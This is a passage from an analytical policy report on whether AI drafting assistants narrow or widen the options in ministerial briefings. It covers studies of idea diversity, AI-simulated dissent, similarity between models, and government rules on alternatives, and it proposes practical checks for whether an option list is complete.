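An official who asks an assistant for forty ways to cut homelessness may well get a list that includes the rule on discharging people to the street, which reviewers in a housing ministry would probably miss. Long lists used to be expensive. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that each new idea costs a company tens to hundreds of dollars, including meetings and travel. A language model can add another for almost nothing. People also tend to stop looking for options early, as Gettys's students and Nutt's managers did.

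Ideas that AI produces with little effort can still be good. Terwiesch and colleagues collected ideas from students and GPT-4 for products that college students might buy for under $50, then asked potential customers how likely they were to buy each one. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth.

### Questions and objections on demand

A minister can also question an assistant directly, without going through officials. The Institute for Government pointed out that this challenges the way officials manage what ministers hear, and thought it could be "extremely positive", because better-informed ministers can push back. In terms of agenda control, the minister gains an easy alternative to relying on the drafter. But the Institute also warned that ministers could pick up "superficial talking points" on any topic and become too attached to them, which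 would make it harder for officials to give good advice.

Ministers already pick up half-formed ideas from newspapers, lobbyists and friends, so this problem isn't new, though an assistant could make it much more frequent. Even a poor idea does some good, because the department then has to explain why it won't work. But this takes officials' time, and a minister who sends them ten such ideas a week will use up a lot of it.

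A small team can use an assistant to simulate objections from people it has no time to meet. *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, describes a small pilot in which researchers used a language model to draft a strategy for reducing violent crime. Their prompt described a set of virtual stakeholders, who assessed the draft against their own concerns and suggested improvements. The model adopted the suggestions that better satisfied the requirements overall, then repeated the process. The final draft was much more detailed, and closer to the evidence, than one from a plain request. RAND considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion, but better for that than a blank page. The accompanying report, *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025), calls the work a first step in combining AI with operations research,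 the mathematics of planning.

This method improves a single strategy rather than producing several different ones. Because the model keeps only suggestions that raise overall satisfaction, it may well discard one that tenants love and landlords hate. A team that wanted a wider range of options could ask to see the rejected suggestions.

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried simulated stakeholders in a live 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Their tool transcribed the discussion as it happened and generated comments from the perspectives of groups who weren't in the room. Participants and facilitators found that it sparked new discussions. Simulating a tenant, for example, is a poor substitute for asking one, because the simulation can draw only on text written by or about tenants. But many briefings go to ministers without anyone having done either.

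### More plans than people can read

The US Air Force has compared human planners with software that proposes courses of action in a simulated battle. In a 2025 experiment, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, with similar accuracy, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the plans would have worked, and a general said that people would have to keep checking them for the foreseeable future.

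The next experiment measured how many plans were usable. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's plans. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than one. This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, so an average tool would presumably have a smaller lead.

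Software can calculate whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a route, but not whether the prison service would cooperate with a new rule on discharges or whether the finance ministry would pay for it. An assistant could therefore give a policy team a long list of options, but with less assurance that they are usable. Someone would also have to cut 300 options down to the four that fit in a briefing, and that person would gain control over which options officials consider.

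### Prompting for variety

The wording of an official's request can greatly affect how varied an assistant's ideas are. The best measurements come from two 2026 studies of ideas for consumer products. They suggest which methods increase variety, but they don't show how many extra policy options a civil servant would get.

Terwiesch and colleagues compared sets of 100 product ideas. They scored variety by average distance in meaning, like Peter and colleagues' spread.

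| Source of the 100 ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| A mix from four suppliers' models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, asked twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per fresh conversation | 0.452 |

A persona might be a nursing student who works night shifts, and a constraint might be that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope. In the step-by-step method, the model drafts short ideas, revises them to be more different from each other, and then writes them up. Personas closed about 83% of the gap between the ideas from a plain request and the students' ideas, constraints closed about 60%, and the step-by-step method closed about 20%.

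Two of the methods made the ideas less varied instead of more. When the researchers told GPT-4o to make its ideas bolder, many of them ended up with similar features, particularly scents. A minister who keeps asking for bolder options might likewise get the same feature added to each one. Asking for each idea in a new conversation reduced variety even more. A hundred officials who each ask an assistant for its best idea may therefore get much less variety between them than one official who asks for a hundred ideas.

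Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, argue that measures based on distance in meaning exaggerate the gap between people and models, because people word the same idea in many ways. They instead gave each idea for a fitness product three labels, for the kind of fitness, the psychological need and the form of the product, and counted the distinct combinations. In sets of 830 ideas, ten from each person or conversation, they found:

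- 85 combinations from GPT-4o with a plain request
- 152 from GPT-4o working step by step
- 196 from people
- 240 from GPT-4o working step by step with ordinary personas.

The personas were randomly chosen ordinary people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. They produced more variety than well-known fitness entrepreneurs did, probably because the entrepreneurs are too similar. Asking people to work step by step didn't help.

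Within a single list, GPT-4o's ideas were no less varied than a person's, and both added about one new label with each idea. But separate conversations with the model tended to begin with the same idea, while different people began with different ones. These results therefore give little reason to expect an assistant to narrow one minister's briefing, but more reason to worry about a government in which hundreds of officials use the same assistant.

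Newer models may offer less variety. Deng and colleagues looked at the first ideas from groups of ten people or ten conversations. A group whose ideas were all alike could cover as few as three labels. People covered 14.3 labels on average, GPT-4o 8.7 and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol only 4.2. Combining personas with step-by-step work still gave the most variety with GPT-5.6 Sol.

More variety isn't always an improvement. In Terwiesch and colleagues' data, the further a student's idea was from anything the model had suggested, the less customers wanted to buy it. Students and models produced equal numbers of ideas that were both novel and popular. Much of what the model missed was therefore of little value. Popularity is a less suitable test for policy, though, because a senior official may need to see an option that few people like, as Johnson needed to see the option of withdrawing from Vietnam.

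An official working on homelessness could ask the assistant to answer as a prison governor, a hospital nurse, a landlord and a tenant in turn, then have it replace any suggestions that overlap. The prison governor's suggestions might well include the discharge rule.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

Argument can also bring out options, which was the idea behind George's multiple advocacy. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests that American agencies could have a model play devil's advocate when they write regulations. An assistant has some advantages in this role because it can produce the opposing case in a minute and, unlike George Ball, has no other assignments or career to protect.

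But people respond less to assigned dissent than to sincere dissent. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere minority with three forms of devil's advocate, and found that the sincere minority led to more and better solutions than any of the three. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth explains that sincere dissent makes people search more widely and consider more alternatives even when the dissenter is wrong. Nemeth thinks organisations favour devil's advocates because they hope to encourage this kind of thinking without the conflict.

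A devil's advocate may still be useful where real disagreement exists. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey had groups of three decide how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups became less inclined to keep backing a losing choice when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. In a department, the role might work best as a safe way for an official who already has doubts to raise them.

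An AI devil's advocate is always assigned its position. People often argue superficially for views they don't hold, according to research reviewed in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), but a model can argue fluently for almost anything. The review also describes an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under certain conditions. Those predictions had answers that researchers could check, but the choice between hostels and rent caps has no such answer.

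*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI dissent in groups that, like a government department, had a hierarchy. The 96 participants worked in groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", on tasks such as choosing whom to promote. In one version, a model challenged the group's view after every eight messages, usually with a question. This made the atmosphere more flexible and participants more satisfied.

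In another version, the junior could also send the model a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Nobody else could tell which objections came from a person. Juniors took part more, but felt less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues warn that such a system may obscure human dissent or lead people to discount it. A junior official might avoid trouble by raising a missing option this way, but senior colleagues might then dismiss it as the machine's idea.

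There is less evidence that AI dissent changes what groups decide. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant reported feeling less alone in disagreeing, but the effect on decisions was subtle. Another participant thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI.

### Is a second model a second opinion?

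Ascher advises officials to ask a model the same question more than once, because agreement between the answers gives greater confidence in the result. This is sensible for catching random errors, but agreement is weak evidence that nothing was left out if all the answers come from models that tend to omit the same things.

Suppose each draft has a 0.6 chance of missing the best option. If four drafts are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If the four have identical omissions, it is still 60%. Most real cases probably fall in between. One simple way to represent them is

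chance that all *n* drafts miss = *cm* + (1 − *c*)*m*^*n*,

where *m* is the chance that one draft misses the option and *c* is the chance that the drafts' omissions are identical rather than independent.

| *c* | All of 4 drafts miss | All of 20 drafts miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 48% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

When an AI's drafts often omit the same options, requesting more drafts soon stops helping, and adding a person can help more than adding many drafts. If someone would miss the best option 70% of the time, but for reasons unrelated to the AI's, the chance that both they and a single AI draft miss it is 42%. That is lower than 20 drafts can achieve when *c* is 0.75.

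Researchers disagree about how similar different models are. In a 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind", in which models repeat themselves and also resemble each other. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers formed just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this in September. Of the responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared, 90% compared time to a river, only 3% compared it to weaving, and the rest used many rarer ideas. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried with newer models.

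Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. On their similarity scale, where 1 means identical, 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8, but 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt did too. The original pairs therefore scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with plainly different ideas. The effect is real but much smaller than the first comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues also did not measure how varied people's answers would be, and people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind exists.

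They also found that rewording the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the measured variety, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Some of the variety gained from clever prompts may therefore be in the wording rather than the ideas, so an official should count the distinct options.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided measures of similarity by asking 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree. In 28 of 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them, and models tended to leave out answers that people often give second, including orange and tomato.

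One-word answers exaggerate the problem for option lists, since a list of ten trees would include more than oaks. But the models also agreed on their second choices. When they didn't name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91% of the time. Short lists from different models are therefore more likely to overlap. The mainstream assistants from the major developers, which departments tend to buy, were the most alike.

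Part of the similarity may come from the text that all models learn from. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave a base model a little post-training that included one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. The model still favored comparing time to a river, which it did in 48% of its answers. They concluded that post-training reveals and amplifies preferences that base models already have. Suppliers could therefore post-train their models quite differently and still have some of the same gaps.

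Combining models from different suppliers can add some variety, though. Terwiesch and colleagues tested models from four suppliers, which scored 0.763 for variety when mixed and 0.736 on average when used separately. But the best model scored 0.756 alone, so choosing a good model mattered nearly as much as using four. Asking a second supplier's model seems more useful than asking the first model again, but less useful than the independent drafts in the calculation.

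### When the choice widens

An assistant is most likely to narrow the options when one hurried official asks one model, once, for a finished briefing. If people in several departments ask in their own words, they may get some of the benefit of personas without inventing any, because a prison official and a housing official start from different problems. A minister who asks directly adds another starting point, provided the officials then develop the result properly.

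Asking a model for more ideas helps, but with limits. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of model ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from each student's idea to the model's nearest one fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Singapore's government has a tool called Ideathon that makes such searches easier. The Institute for Government says it uses several models and lets officials adjust how creative the answers are. Any department that generates long lists also needs people with time to read them, and Ascher argues that this need should limit how much an agency uses a model at all.

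The evidence that people should list options before they see an AI draft is indirect. When Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o problems that students had identified and asked for new solutions, variety rose from 0.679 to 0.739. Deng and colleagues cite experiments in which product developers who saw existing products first came up with fewer and less novel ideas. Neither result involves a briefing, but the precaution need take only ten minutes. The person in the calculation who missed the best option 70% of the time was useful only because their omissions were unrelated to the model's, and listing options before opening the assistant would help keep them unrelated.

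## What do existing rules require about alternatives?

Several governments require officials to consider alternatives before recommending a policy, and reviewers or judges decide whether they considered enough of them. These rules show what happens when officials have to defend a list of options to someone outside their team, although they were not designed for everyday submissions.

| System | What it covers | What officials must do | Who checks |
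|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Green Book | Public spending and new regulation | Make a long list, cut it to about five options and keep business as usual among them | The Treasury for the largest spending proposals, an independent committee for regulation |
| EU impact assessments | The European Commission's most important proposals | Compare several options with a baseline in which policy stays the same | The Regulatory Scrutiny Board |
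| US environmental review | Federal projects, funding and permits with significant environmental effects | Study a reasonable range of alternatives, including no action | Judges, if someone sues |
| US intelligence standard ICD 203 | Intelligence analysis | Assess plausible alternative explanations and outcomes | The intelligence agencies' own reviewers |

### Building a long list and cutting it down

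The Green Book tells British officials how to compare the costs, benefits and risks of different options. Departments must follow it for proposals that involve significant public spending, and should use it for new regulation too. In the current edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), officials settle the objective first and then make a long list of ways to achieve it. The recommended method divides every option into five choices:

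- **Scope:** which people or places the policy covers.
- **Solution:** what the government does, such as building something, taxing, regulating or running an information campaign.
- **Delivery:** which organisation does the work.
- **Implementation:** whether to start with a pilot, phase the policy in or do it all at once.
- **Funding:** who pays.

Officials, outside experts and other interested people meet in workshops to rate the possibilities under each heading. Green means best, amber means acceptable, and red means the possibility fails and is dropped. The participants write down a reason for every rating, then combine the green and amber choices into complete options.

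The worked example is a road programme linking up to five cities. Leaving aside business as usual, it has four possible scopes, four solutions, three kinds of contractor, three timetables and four ways of paying, which makes 576 combinations. After the options are rated, three scopes, three solutions, two kinds of contractor, two timetables and one way of paying remain, or 36 combinations. Officials then shortlist about four of these alongside business as usual.

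All 576 options are roads, not railways or bus services, because someone had already decided on a road programme, and under the Green Book a project doesn't have to justify the programme above it. This rule saves officials from reopening every earlier decision, but it also means a very long list can contain only one type of option. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) acknowledged that business cases, the documents that support spending proposals, typically address "what is the best way to undertake this project?" rather than which project is right for an area.

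The standard shortlist has a similar weakness. It contains business as usual, a "do minimum" that only just meets the objective, the preferred way forward, and a less and a more ambitious version of it. For homelessness, that could mean the present number of hostel places, then 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 more. Officials may add options of a different kind but don't have to. The range of sizes is still useful, since a minister can see whether 1,000 places would achieve nearly as much as 2,000. But it also puts the preferred option in the middle, as drafters of war plans liked to do.

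Business as usual always reaches the shortlist, even if it fails to meet the objective. Under it, people and public bodies would still respond to the problem with the money they have. The Treasury warns that if officials exaggerate the costs and risks of business as usual, government action will look too attractive. A drafter in Romer and Rosenthal's model would gain from the same exaggeration.

### What British reviewers find

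The Green Book acknowledges that officials are often tempted to skip the long list and go straight to analysing a few options in detail. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, found that nine of the 24 business cases in one of its reviews had not considered a long list. It often sees business cases that seem to justify a solution someone has already chosen. For the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, it found that the government had not considered other ways of supporting the project that could have cost consumers less.

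New regulation gets a more systematic check. According to *RPC opinions and ratings explained*, the independent Regulatory Policy Committee rates each assessment red or green for its identification of options, and also rates its rationale and its justification of the preferred way forward. A red rating means the committee has major concerns about the evidence and analysis.

The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) reports that 70% of 122 assessments since 2023 passed when departments first submitted them, and 95% passed in the end. The committee returned 28% with a notice of its concerns, particularly about the rationale and the identification of options. It did not count these two problems separately, so up to about 30% of assessments could have failed at first because of their options. The housing ministry did worst,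 with 60% of its first submissions not fit for purpose.

The Regulatory Policy Committee sometimes names the options it thinks are missing. *RPC case histories* (2020), its guide for departments, describes a bill that would give ministers more power over fuel companies to protect supplies. The committee suggested that the department also discuss an emergency reserve, rationing, buying fuel in advance and better supply routes. It also noticed that the two options for the minimum age for playing the National Lottery differed only in which games they covered. The committee found these gaps because its reviewers had time to think about what else the government could do, and it was their job to do so.

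### When the Commission skips the assessment

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, sends its impact assessments to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board before adopting a proposal. The Board is part of the Commission but works independently of the departments whose drafts it reviews. Its opinion on each draft can be positive, positive with reservations or negative. After a negative opinion, the department must revise its assessment and resubmit it. The Board's *Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation* records that new rules on what investment funds must disclose about sustainability needed a second opinion, which was "positive with reservations".

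The *RSB Annual Report 2023* reports that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed 50 impact assessments in 2023. The Board's overall verdict covers everything from the definition of the problem to the estimates of cost, so a count of negative opinions would not show how often the range of options was at fault.

The Board can criticise an impact assessment only if the Commission writes one. In February 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their supply chains for harm. It treated this package, known as Omnibus I, as urgent and produced no impact assessment. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, later found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared the package.

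The Commission is now revising its rules. In *By invitation only*, a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) object that the revision would let a single commissioner decide on exemptions from consultation. They also found that large companies and companies linked to American interests were over-represented among those the Commission consulted on Omnibus I. Consultation is one of the main ways officials learn of options they hadn't thought of, though these criticisms concern who is consulted rather than which options officials list. At a debate in September, the European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society, backed simpler rules but wanted stronger evidence and clearer safeguards (*Better regulation does not mean deregulation*, 2026).

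### Alternatives in American courts

American environmental review gives outsiders the most power over a list of options, because they can go to court. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, a federal agency must study a project's significant environmental effects in an environmental impact statement that also covers alternatives. Since 2023 the act has specified a reasonable range of alternatives, including no action, that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need.

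Regulations from 1978 called the section on alternatives "the heart of the environmental impact statement". Judges applied the duty with a rule of reason. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that an agency need not study every alternative anyone could conceive of, so most disputes were about what was reasonable. Three decisions by appeals courts show how this worked:

- In 1991 a court allowed aviation officials to study only two alternatives for a cargo hub at Toledo's airport, approving the expansion or not. They had defined the goal as helping to launch the hub in Toledo, so other cities were irrelevant.
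- In 1997 a court rejected a study of a new reservoir in Illinois. The Army Corps of Engineers had assumed that one source must supply both of the reservoir's intended customers, which ruled out separate sources before the study began.
- In 1999 a court rejected a Forest Service study of a land exchange in Washington State. Apart from no action, the study had compared only two nearly identical alternatives.

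Johnson's working group on Vietnam might have failed the 1999 test. The other two decisions depended on the statement of purpose, which has the same function as the first line of a briefing. Judges agreed that an agency could not define its purpose so narrowly that only one option was left, but they disagreed about when an agency had done so.

Winning such a case did not guarantee a different decision. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA does not prohibit unwise decisions as long as they are informed, so an agency could study a better alternative and still choose its original plan.

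In 2025 both the regulations and the courts' approach changed. In February the White House Council on Environmental Quality announced that it was withdrawing the central regulations, which left agencies with the act and their own procedures. On 29 May the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about a railway that would carry oil from Utah's Uinta Basin. The railway's impact statement ran to 3,600 pages, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, but a lower court had ruled that it needed more on the effects of oil drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Five justices joined an opinion that the main principle for judges in NEPA cases is "deference" to agencies, as Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference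 in NEPA Review* (2025) reports.

The case was about environmental effects, not alternatives, and the opinion still describes identifying feasible alternatives as part of an agency's task. But judges must now defer to agencies on the scope and content of their statements, which probably includes how many alternatives to study. Even if a statement is flawed, a court need not cancel the project's approval. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, criticise how some lower courts had applied NEPA and argue that the ruling ended an era. An analysis from Columbia Law School leaves open whether the Court clarified or modified the existing standards or announced new ones. An agency that compared two nearly identical alternatives today could still lose in court, but its opponent would have a harder case to make.

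### Alternative explanations in intelligence

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for American intelligence analysis. The Director of National Intelligence issued it in 2007, after the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction, and revised it in 2015. One standard requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when they are very uncertain or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should also name indicators that, if observed, would make an alternative more or less likely. Suppose satellite images show trucks leaving a military base. An analyst who expects an attack should consider whether the trucks are leaving for an exercise, and explain what they would probably do next in each case. Agencies check a selection of their own reports against the standards, and an ombudsman hears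 concerns about bias.

These alternatives are explanations and forecasts, not courses of action, and American intelligence analysts aren't supposed to recommend policy. An intelligence paper could therefore fully meet the standard and still leave a president with one option. But different explanations of a problem often suggest different remedies. If a housing briefing had to consider several reasons why rough sleeping had risen, and one was that prisons were discharging people with nowhere to live, a rule on discharges would be an obvious option. A requirement to consider several explanations might have helped Nutt's Ohio director find the loophole sooner.

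### Real options and token ones

An official who has already chosen a policy can satisfy most of these rules by adding options nobody would pick. Civil Service World's *Regulation 'too often the default response' to policy problems, report warns* reports that people interviewed by the think tank Re:State said options assessments are often written after a decision to regulate, to justify it. The interviews don't establish how often this happens, but their accounts are consistent with what the National Audit Office saw in business cases.

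The Regulatory Policy Committee's case histories include what looks like a token option. The transport department wanted mandatory safety standards for small fishing boats and compared them with a voluntary code. The department's first assessment gave the code almost the same costs as the mandatory standards and no benefits, so no minister could sensibly have chosen it. After the committee commented, the department assumed that few owners would follow the code, lowered its estimated costs accordingly, and included some benefits.

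Rejecting a voluntary option can also be sincere. Before Britain required large employers to publish their gender pay gaps, it asked them to do so voluntarily. Almost 280 signed up to the scheme, but only five published their figures. Those results are a reason to reject the voluntary option, and a minister can check them.

Reviewers don't always insist on fully developed alternatives. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Duty to inform workers of right to join a union* (2025) describes the business department's assessment of a duty to tell workers that they may join a union. The second option was "all other combinations" of what the department was consulting on, and the assessment passed. The combinations differed mainly in how often and by what means employers would tell their workers, so spelling them all out might not have been worth the effort.

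Listing more options sometimes changes the decision. The transport department had proposed banning tyres aged ten years or more from the front axles of lorries, buses and coaches, and from some minibus axles. Responses to its consultation raised the estimated annual cost to business from £0.6 million to £5 million. The department then switched to another option, which was easy to do because the document already included it.

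The timing of an assessment probably matters more than the number of options in it. For urgent laws, British departments may send their assessment to the Regulatory Policy Committee after ministers have collectively agreed on a policy, according to the committee's *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025). Some of that bill's assessments failed at first, and the housing ministry then added a wider range of options. This gave Parliament a better account of the alternatives, but came too late to widen the choice ministers had when they agreed. The rise in the committee's pass rate from 70% to 95% is good evidence that scrutiny improves documents, but much weaker evidence that it changes policies.

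### What would work for a confidential briefing

Some of these requirements would take a drafter almost no effort. Any submission can include a fair description of business as usual and a line explaining why each serious alternative was dropped. Under the Green Book, the effort should match the size of the decision, so a two-page paper would not need workshops and 576 combinations.

Independent review is harder to copy because ministers take thousands of decisions in each parliament, while the Regulatory Policy Committee has examined fewer than one assessment a week since 2023. A similar body could review only a small sample of submissions, mostly after the minister had decided. American intelligence agencies review work this way, which at least shows that secrecy and speed don't rule out a standard on alternatives.

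Of the safeguards in these rules, outside pressure carries over least to briefings. People who sue under NEPA or respond to a consultation often want the option that officials left out. In 2025 HM Treasury promised that the government would publish business cases for major projects, which would let campaigners and journalists look for gaps in those too. But a tenants' group that wants a rent cap can't object when a briefing leaves it out, because the group never sees the briefing.

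The Green Book's chapters on generating and cutting options, last updated in February 2026, don't mention AI drafting. Neither does the Regulatory Policy Committee's guide to options, updated in September 2025. ICD 203's text dates from 2015, before AI drafting assistants existed. The duties in all three documents apply whether a person or an AI writes the first draft, so an official can't excuse a missing option by blaming the software.

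But these rules work partly because following them takes effort. Writing a plausible long list after the decision, with a reason for rejecting each option, used to take a team several days. An AI assistant can do it in a minute, and a reviewer would struggle to tell the result from the record of a real search. An assistant can write an honest long list just as quickly, before anyone has a favourite. The workshops recommended in the Green Book would help to distinguish the two, because participants have to explain the evidence behind their views to one another. However, the workshops are optional, and a drafter working alone with an assistant can skip them.

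## How could an option list be checked for completeness?

Nobody has a complete list of feasible options to check a briefing against. A reviewer can look up a cost or a date, but can only look for signs that an option is missing. For example, someone else may have thought of an option that the briefing leaves out, or the listed options may all be of the same kind.

Deciding which gaps matter is also a political judgement. The homelessness draft had no rent cap, which a tenants' group would call a serious omission but a landlords' group would welcome. A civil servant would therefore favour one side whether they added the cap or left it out. It is probably safest for reviewers to report what is missing and let the minister's office decide whether it matters. Ministers can help by saying at the start which kinds of option they have ruled out, as long as somebody writes that down.

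### Lists written before the draft

The most direct check is to have people list options before they see what the assistant wrote:

1. Two or three officials, preferably from different teams, each spend ten minutes listing options alone.
2. They save their lists, and only then does the drafter open the assistant.
3. Someone compares the lists with the draft and marks every option that appears in only one place.
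4. The drafter adds each option missing from the draft or writes a line explaining why not.

With three officials and a 20-minute comparison, this takes 50 minutes of staff time. The officials should work alone because, in Gettys's experiments, combining separate lists produced more options than group discussion did.

This check compares the assistant with people, as the definition of narrowing requires, so it is the most important one for a department that wants to know whether assistants are narrowing its briefings.

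Comparing officials' lists with the assistant's can mislead in both directions. Officials who know that someone will compare their lists may try harder than an ordinary drafter would, which makes the assistant look worse. Officials who use an assistant every day may start to think of the same options as it does, so the comparison would find few gaps even if both lists had become narrower. Submissions from before 2023 offer a second comparison, since people almost certainly wrote them without an assistant, but some of their options will be out of date.

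### A checklist of option types

A quicker check is to sort the options by what the government would actually do. Five common types are regulating, taxing, spending, informing people and doing nothing. Here is the homelessness example again:

| Type | In the assistant's draft | Elsewhere among the twelve feasible options |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | None | Rent cap, longer notice periods, the rule on discharges |
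| Tax | None | None |
| Spend | All four options | Help with rent, empty homes, office conversions, help for migrants |
| Inform | None | None |
| Do nothing | None | Leave policy as it is |

The draft covers one of the five types, and even the supposedly full set of twelve covers only three. That set leaves out a tax on empty homes and a campaign telling tenants where to get help before they lose their homes. Either could be a bad idea, but a drafter who fills in the table would at least consider them.

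This takes about five minutes and doesn't need a second person. Its weakness is that the types are broad. Eight of the twelve options involve spending, so a list with one option of each type would pass even though it left out seven of them. Some options also fit two types. Converting offices could mean paying for the work or relaxing the planning rules that prevent it.

The choice of types has political consequences too. If "repeal an existing rule" were a sixth type, every briefing would have to consider deregulation. A department could reduce the temptation to choose types that favour a particular outcome by fixing them in advance and using them for every subject.

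### How many options has nobody listed?

Two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many options both miss. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers used it to estimate animal populations. Epidemiologists later adapted it to count cases of disease, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains. Suppose an ecologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish caught have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish, so there are about 500.

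Researchers have done the same with literature searches. *Roles for librarians in systematic reviews* cites work by McKibbon, who used the method to estimate how many studies might turn up for a systematic review, which tries to find all the research on a question. The simplest formula is

estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) ÷ number of items on both.

The same method could work for policy options. Say an official lists eight options, an assistant lists six, and four appear on both lists. The official has found four of the assistant's six, or two-thirds. If the official has also found two-thirds of all the options, there must be 12 in total. The two lists contain ten different options, so about two remain unseen. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's formula, a variant that works better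 with small numbers. For these two lists, it gives a total of 11.6.

If one model wrote both lists, all six options on the shorter list might also appear on the longer one. The estimate would then fall to eight, the number of different options on the two lists, so nothing would seem to be missing. But the lists would agree because they came from the same model. The method needs independent sources, so a second draft from the same assistant can't show whether the first is complete.

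The result depends heavily on the number of shared options:

| Options on both lists | Different options found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A reviewer has to decide which options count as the same. If the official wrote "more help with rent" and the assistant wrote "raise housing benefit in expensive cities", the reviewer could reasonably count these as one option or two. That decision could change the estimate from 12 to 16.

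Even two people working independently will usually get too low a figure, because some options are much easier to think of than others. For example, there might be 30 feasible options, of which ten are obvious and 20 are obscure. If each person has a 60% chance of listing each obvious option and a 10% chance of listing each obscure one, then on average each person would list eight options, and 3.8 would appear on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula would then give a total of about 17, not 30. Options that neither person could have thought of don't affect the estimate.

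So the result is better treated as the minimum number of unseen options. If it is high, the drafter should keep looking, but a result of zero is hardly a reason to stop. It also can't show which options are missing or whether any of them is worth having.

### Changing the name or the problem

Another check is to send the assistant the same request with one detail changed, such as the minister's name. Loi, Marsh and Helming (2026) call this a swap test in _Orientierungshilfe Chatbots & demokratische Entscheidungsträger*innen_, guidance that AlgorithmWatch published for politicians and officials. They recommend changing the emphasis or the audience and seeing whether the recommendations or priorities change much. AlgorithmWatch ran similar tests with the names of German politicians.

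A single swap proves little, because an assistant can give different answers to an identical request. If an option appears in half of all drafts, two drafts will disagree about it half the time whatever name they carry. A fairer test would go like this:

1. Send the original request ten times and count how often each option appears.
2. Change only the name, send the request ten more times and count again.
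3. Look for options whose count changed a lot.

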